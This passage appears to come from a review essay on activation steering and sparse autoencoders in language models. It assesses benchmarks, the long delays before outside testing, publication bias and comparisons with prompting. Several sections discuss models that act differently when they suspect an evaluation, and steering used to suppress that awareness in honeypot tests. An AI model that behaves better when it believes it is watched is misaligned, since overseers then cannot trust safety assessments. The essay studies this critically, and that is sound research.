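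Fixed vectors can also stop the loops. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) used gradients to make a different small edit to the same model. Most of the edit acted on internal numbers that hardly vary between tokens, so it amounted to adding a constant. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model gave the same accuracy as an edit of this kind. With a 4,096-token limit, one of Syed's edits scored 39.5 percent and Astra's scored 6.7 percent, but Astra's did better at the full limit of 32,768 tokens.

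Users may not need any of these edits. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited model scores 44 to 52 percent in its default setting, with long reasoning mode switched off. Maier's *Weight-Space Programming* (2026) points out that the edit removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra raised the score only from 6.8 to 7.7 percent.

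### Broad targets, tuned strengths and averages

Most of the successes target broad behaviours. Sycophancy or looping can appear at almost any point in an answer, so steering at every token has many chances to work, whereas a formatting rule may depend on a few exact tokens. Researchers also measured the outcome in the model's own answers and usually adjusted the steering strength to the model and behaviour. The same is true of the RePS vectors on AxBench and of the vector that made Hua's model write code as if deployed.

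But the scores for the 50 behaviours, the 53 traits and preventative steering are all averages, reported without the share of inputs for which steering moved the score the wrong way. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also reports the share of answers that score at least 50 out of 100 for the trait, but readers can't tell from this how many answers would have scored higher without the vector.

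An average close to the maximum does limit the number of failures. If scores run from 0 to 100 and average $\mu$, the share of answers below 50 can't exceed

$$\frac{100-\mu}{50}$$

The personality traits on Llama averaged 90.8, so up to 18 percent of the answers could have failed to show the trait clearly. The misaligned behaviours averaged 71.3, which raises that limit to 57 percent.

The Astra edit leaves less room for hidden failures because the unedited model, in its reasoning mode, solved only 7.9 percent of the MATH-500 problems. The edit therefore can't have turned more than 7.9 percent of the answers from right to wrong.

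## Did use run ahead of testing?

Researchers had been using the main steering methods for seven to sixteen months before outsiders published large tests of the claims behind them. In safety assessments, use also came before outside testing. In products, testing came first, and poor results discouraged use. The delay in research is partly explained by how the methods spread, which was decentralized, but similar tests of sparse autoencoders took about as long to appear even though large laboratories promoted them.

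### How long the tests took

The table lists the main cases, each with an early test by people who hadn't introduced the method. Smaller tests may have come sooner, so most of the delays are upper limits.

| Use | Began | Claim behind it | Outside test | Result | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering attention heads | June 2023 | Makes answers more truthful | Pres and colleagues, October 2024 | Modest effect, though larger than CAA's | 16 |
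| CAA | December 2023 | Moves the model towards a chosen behaviour | Tan and colleagues, July 2024 | True on average, but almost half the questions moved the wrong way for some behaviours | 7 |
| CAA in written answers | December 2023 | Effects on lettered answers carry over | Pres and colleagues, October 2024 | Small effects | 10 |
| Difference in means instead of a prompt | December 2023 | Can match or beat a prompt | Wu and colleagues, January 2025 | Prompting far ahead | 13 |
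| SAE components | May 2024 | A component controls the concept on its label | Wu and colleagues, January 2025 | Far behind prompting, partly because of poor labels | 8 |
| Suppressing evaluation awareness in honeypots | September 2025 | Shows how a model acts when it doesn't suspect a test | UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | A vector about a bookshelf had a similar effect | at least 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model | November 2026 | A language model can program another's weights | Wang and colleagues, November 2026 | The edit was a form of steering | under 1 |

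The UK institute followed a procedure that Anthropic published in February 2026, so its test can't have come earlier. Hua's group also tested steering against evaluation awareness and got a favourable result, but its test used a harmless coding habit instead of a honeypot.

The idea that a vector stands for the concept it is named after went the longest without systematic tests. Zou and colleagues promoted it in October 2023, but the detailed studies of whether different vectors have the same effect date from 2026. An early warning came in July 2024, when Jacob Goldman-Wetzler and Alex Turner described in a forum post more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that each made a model write code (cited in Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*).

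A delay of about a year is not long in science, but steering research was growing quickly. Wehner and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that more than 100 papers had appeared in the previous year. Many researchers therefore built on the early results before the main criticisms came out.

### Research, safety assessments and products

The delay in testing did limited harm to research that used vectors only to check whether a direction affects a model's behaviour, because later tests confirmed that vectors usually have a real effect on average. The delay mattered more for researchers who took successful steering as proof of how a model represents a concept, or who proposed vectors as a better way to control models.

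In safety assessments, use did run ahead of testing. Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, 14 months after Tan's group warned that vectors can have the opposite of their intended effect and pick up unintended features of their training examples. At that point, nobody outside the company had tested whether steering gave the right answer in a honeypot. Anthropic ran its own comparison with random SAE components and described its doubts.

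Some readers were less cautious. Around the start of December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which uses the experiment as its motivating example and gives a figure of roughly 8 percent for the misalignment that steering revealed. That is the top of Anthropic's range, and most of the vectors produced less. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the same change of direction, Nanda (2025) credited the success to a vector from a single pair of prompts. He didn't mention that ten of the vectors were SAE components, which also reduced the model's talk of being tested. Two months later, before the UK institute had repeated the honeypot experiments, Anthropic gave steering a larger role in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

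There is a good defence of using steering early. Without it, Anthropic had only a perfect score from a model that kept remarking that it was in a test, and adding an imperfect second measurement was more informative than relying on that score alone. This defence is strongest when steering uncovers a problem. An untested method could do real harm if a developer steers a model, sees no misbehaviour and takes this as evidence of safety. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* warns against such reliance, noting that evaluation awareness went from a curiosity in March 2024 to a serious obstacle for outside testers by February 2026. Its evidence that steering will fail as quickly as evaluation awareness grew is weak, but developers would need to recheck the method on each new model anyway.

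In products, testing mostly came first. Google DeepMind tried steering on Gemini before releasing anything, and dropped it once prompting matched its results. Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered users a steering tool, and *Mind the Coherence Gap* describes an outside test of it on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The test covered ten goals with 30 prompts each, and a model scored the answers. Plain prompting did best overall. The tool on its own made the answers less coherent and produced too little of the target behaviour. The test was small, but its results are consistent with those of the larger comparisons.

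### The argument that decentralized spread caused the delay

One explanation for the delay is that steering spread without anyone coordinating the research. A researcher could make a vector in minutes on one graphics processor, and a model that turned every topic to weddings made a memorable demonstration. Each group chose its own questions and measure of success. A shared benchmark would have helped everyone, but no one was responsible for building one, which takes months and brings less attention than a new method.

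*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a November 2024 AI Alignment Forum post by Joschka Braun, Daniel Tan and four others, supports much of this account. They wrote that steering methods are often unreliable outside the setting they were built for, that common measures exaggerate their effects, and that researchers rarely compare methods on the same data. They gave the example of a test comparing function vectors with in-context vectors, another substitute for the examples in a prompt. Function vectors did well on tasks such as translation but pushed sentiment in the wrong direction, while in-context vectors did poorly on translation and similar tasks. Both methods had looked successful in the papers that introduced them because each paper used tasks that suited its own method.

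In their post, Braun, Tan and the others also warned that steering can do hidden damage to a model's abilities. In some of Stickland's tests, it had worsened answers to complex questions about as much as halving the computation used to train the model. They recommended shared benchmarks with long answers, conversations and tasks for AI agents, and asked researchers to look for failures and publish them. They also suggested running small versions of popular tests to detect damage, developing a theory of when steering should work, and trying methods that don't assume concepts are straight directions. They still thought steering might suit particular uses, such as changing when a model refuses requests.

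The best available numbers on what researchers were testing come from Wehner and colleagues, who read more than 130 papers and collected publication statistics for 87 that had appeared by the end of August 2024. Sixty of the 87 mainly proposed improvements to the methods, 22 mainly applied them to a problem, and only three set out to evaluate existing methods. About 35 percent of papers reported how steering affected a model's general abilities.

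Only 24 papers compared steering with prompting, fewer than one in five of those the researchers had read. Even if all 24 were among the 87, the share would be only 28 percent. Steering outperformed prompting in 18 of them, or three quarters, which is very different from the AXBENCH result. Wehner and colleagues caution that most of the comparisons come from papers proposing a steering method, whose authors have little reason to spend time on a good prompt. The tested behaviours also differed. AXBENCH tests whether a model mentions a topic, while many of the earlier papers tested truthfulness or harmfulness.

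Selective publication probably made the record look better as well. For the seven most commonly steered concepts, including truthfulness, toxicity and refusal, Wehner and colleagues counted 83 successful experiments and two failures. Suppose that steering really succeeds in a share $p$ of experiments, and that researchers publish every success but only a share $q$ of failures. The published success rate is then

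$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

A published record of 83 successes and 2 failures can't show that failures are rare. Steering could succeed only 60 percent of the time and still produce that record if researchers published every success but only one failure in 28. The true success rate may well be higher, because researchers tend to choose concepts that others have already steered, and an experiment counts as a success if it significantly improves on the unsteered model.

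Early attempts at a common test also had problems. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compares CAA, the method of Zou's group and Inference-Time Intervention on the same questions. When steering towards coordination with other AIs, the average probability of the target answer was 69 percent with CAA, 47 percent with Zou's method and 42 percent with Inference-Time Intervention. But the comparison builds on CAA's experimental setup and steers every method at layer 13, which CAA's developers had found best for the smaller Llama 2 model, so the other methods might have done better at layers chosen for them.

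### Critics in the same community

Decentralization does not seem to be the whole explanation, because it would lead us to expect criticism to come late and from outsiders. Much of the criticism came from the same loose community that had spread the method. Tan's paper appeared only seven months after CAA and used some of the same datasets, and *A Sober Look* appeared on a sister site of the forum where Turner had introduced his vectors.

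Steering was easy to test for the same reasons it was easy to adopt. Tan's group could examine CAA on 40 datasets because the questions, the method and the models were all public. But the UK AI Security Institute had to use GLM-5 to check Anthropic's honeypot experiments, because outsiders can't steer Claude. A central organisation can therefore slow independent testing by keeping its models closed.

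Large laboratories had staff and authority that the wider community lacked, but Google DeepMind's Gemini project still had small test sets and a scoring error. The team did at least compare its vector with prompting and fine-tuning, and act on the result.

A broader explanation is the speed of AI research. Da Silva and colleagues note that the number of AI publications nearly tripled between 2010 and 2022, and argue that researchers skip basic scientific questions as they rush to improve benchmark scores and find new abilities. This would delay testing in any popular part of the field, with or without a central body in charge. Both this explanation and the decentralization argument could be true, but decentralization explains why steering had so many separate datasets better than it explains why tests took about a year to appear.

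### The same delay with sparse autoencoders

SAEs are a useful comparison because large laboratories led much of their development. Anthropic drew wide attention to them in October 2023 with *Towards Monosemanticity*, which split a small language model's activations into components people could interpret. By April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic research on them.

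Clear comparisons with simpler methods took more than a year to accumulate. A 2024 workshop paper found that SAEs were not yet competitive at removing dangerous knowledge from models. AXBENCH reported poor steering results for SAEs in January 2025. In February, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reported that probes using SAE components did not beat ordinary probes overall. It also noted how few negative results existed at the time. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, said that SAEs had repeatedly looked promising until the team made a serious effort to find a strong baseline, and that the team had wanted SAEs to win.

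In March 2025, 17 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They had tried to detect harmful requests, including some disguised with jailbreaks absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect even on these new jailbreaks. A probe using a single SAE component couldn't fit even the training examples, and one using about 20 components fitted them well but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. SAEs did help the researchers notice misleading formatting differences in their data.

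Smith and colleagues said that this result alone wouldn't have changed their plans. They also considered the outside studies on steering, probing and unlearning, and how hard it was to find convincing cases where SAEs beat a baseline. They moved their effort to other work and speculated that the field had put too much into SAEs.

The team later blamed its choice of measurements. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations with few active components, without knowing what each improvement would make possible. It learned little about whether SAEs were useful until it tried them on practical tasks. Nanda says they proved quite good at suggesting explanations that researchers hadn't thought of. But when researchers already knew the concept they wanted to detect or change, SAEs did worse than two simpler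 baselines, linear probes and steering vectors.

In a comment on the team's post, Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of *Representation Engineering*, instead blamed the delay on a culture of deference to admired researchers and said the outcome had been foreseeable. He isn't a neutral observer, since his paper presented its approach as an alternative to the kind of interpretability that SAEs belong to. But deference could slow criticism at least as much in a field with a few dominant laboratories as in a scattered one.

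DeepMind could reassign its own staff after a bad result, but work on SAEs continued elsewhere. Six months after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic used SAE components in its assessment of Sonnet 4.5. Some outside researchers improved the labels, while others looked for deeper faults. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known, and found that the SAEs recovered only 9 percent of those features.

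Two techniques are too few to isolate the effect of decentralization. SAEs take more compute to train than steering vectors, and real models have no list of correct components to check them against, so we would expect testing to take longer. Outside researchers also helped develop SAEs. Still, the history of SAEs gives no reason to think that steering would have had better tests sooner if a few laboratories had controlled it. With both techniques, researchers spent a long time on measurements that were easy to improve before asking whether a simpler method worked better on practical tasks.

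### What the originators say now

Turner lowered his expectations of steering after the Gemini project. When he announced the results, which he wrote up with Mark Kurzeja, he called them largely negative and said he was publishing them to improve scientific understanding of steering. He later said that the results had been hard to accept, that he had noticed himself looking for ways around the evidence, and that losing a bet had hurt most. His account helps explain why a method needs testers with no stake in it.

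Nina Panickssery, the lead author of the CAA paper, is ambivalent about steering. In late October 2025, she wrote that she instinctively cringed a little when she saw yet another paper on using it to change a model's behaviour, because the idea struck her as naive. It seemed to her to go against the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods using more computation tend to beat hand-made adjustments. Developers could instead train for the behaviour they want, with better data or a better reward.

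She then gave a reason to continue, which was that developers may want a change that they can't easily describe in a prompt or illustrate with examples. A model learns a rich set of concepts during training, and working directly with those concepts might then be the cleanest approach. She said her doubts were about controlling models in production, not about steering in safety tests or in experiments on how models work.

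Her argument depends on vectors capturing the model's concepts. She suggested that CAA might come closer to doing this than training on the same prompts, because it has fewer ways to fit accidental details, but added that she should check for new research. Later evidence, such as the finding that "risk-taking" vectors worked largely through big numbers, is not encouraging, but it doesn't compare how well CAA and training capture concepts.

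### Whether the criticism changed practice

The clearest change is in the use of prompting as a baseline. In *On representation steering* (July 2025), Zhengxuan Wu, the first author of AXBENCH, advised researchers always to start with a prompting baseline. He also challenged the common claim that steering is worth using because it takes few computing resources. A prompt needs no training, and although it takes more memory and computation to run than a vector, few users would notice the difference. A prompt takes up memory in proportion to its share of the text, so in a conversation of 4,096 tokens, a 100-token prompt accounts for about 2.4 percent of the memory the model uses to keep track of the text. Wu puts the figure for a vector at roughly 0.02 percent. By his estimate, even a 400-token prompt adds only 0.24 percent to the computation.

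*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* cites this advice as its reason for always including a prompting baseline. Heyman and Vandeputte underline the steering results that beat prompting in their detailed tables. Work on evaluation awareness also uses prompting baselines. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* compares its vectors with prompts that push the model towards and away from believing that it is being evaluated.

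Comparisons with better baselines don't always favour prompting. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) tests steering on summaries of news articles. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, steering at strength 1 matched or exceeded prompting for topic and sentiment, but prompting was better at making the text more complex. Doubling the strength increased the effect but damaged the writing. With larger models the two methods were about equal, because prompting gained more from the increase in size.

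AXBENCH also met the call for a common benchmark, though it appeared only two months after *A Sober Look* and must have been under way already. Several others have followed. Yang and colleagues list SteeringSafety, which looks at nine aspects of safety; CLaS-Bench, which covers 32 languages; SteerEval, which varies how broad or specific the target is; and FaithSteer-BENCH. They built their own suite because each of these covers only part of what a developer needs to know. Researchers now have many shared tests but still none that most of them use, and a new method can look best on the benchmark that suits it.

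The reporting of results for individual inputs has changed less, and most of the recent favourable studies still give only averages. Researchers also still use old methods of making vectors. For example, Anthropic made four of its vectors for Sonnet 4.5 from a single pair of prompts each.

It is unclear how typical the improved papers are. Wehner's group collected publication statistics only up to August 2024, before AXBENCH and *A Sober Look* appeared, and there seems to be no later count of how many steering papers include a prompting baseline.
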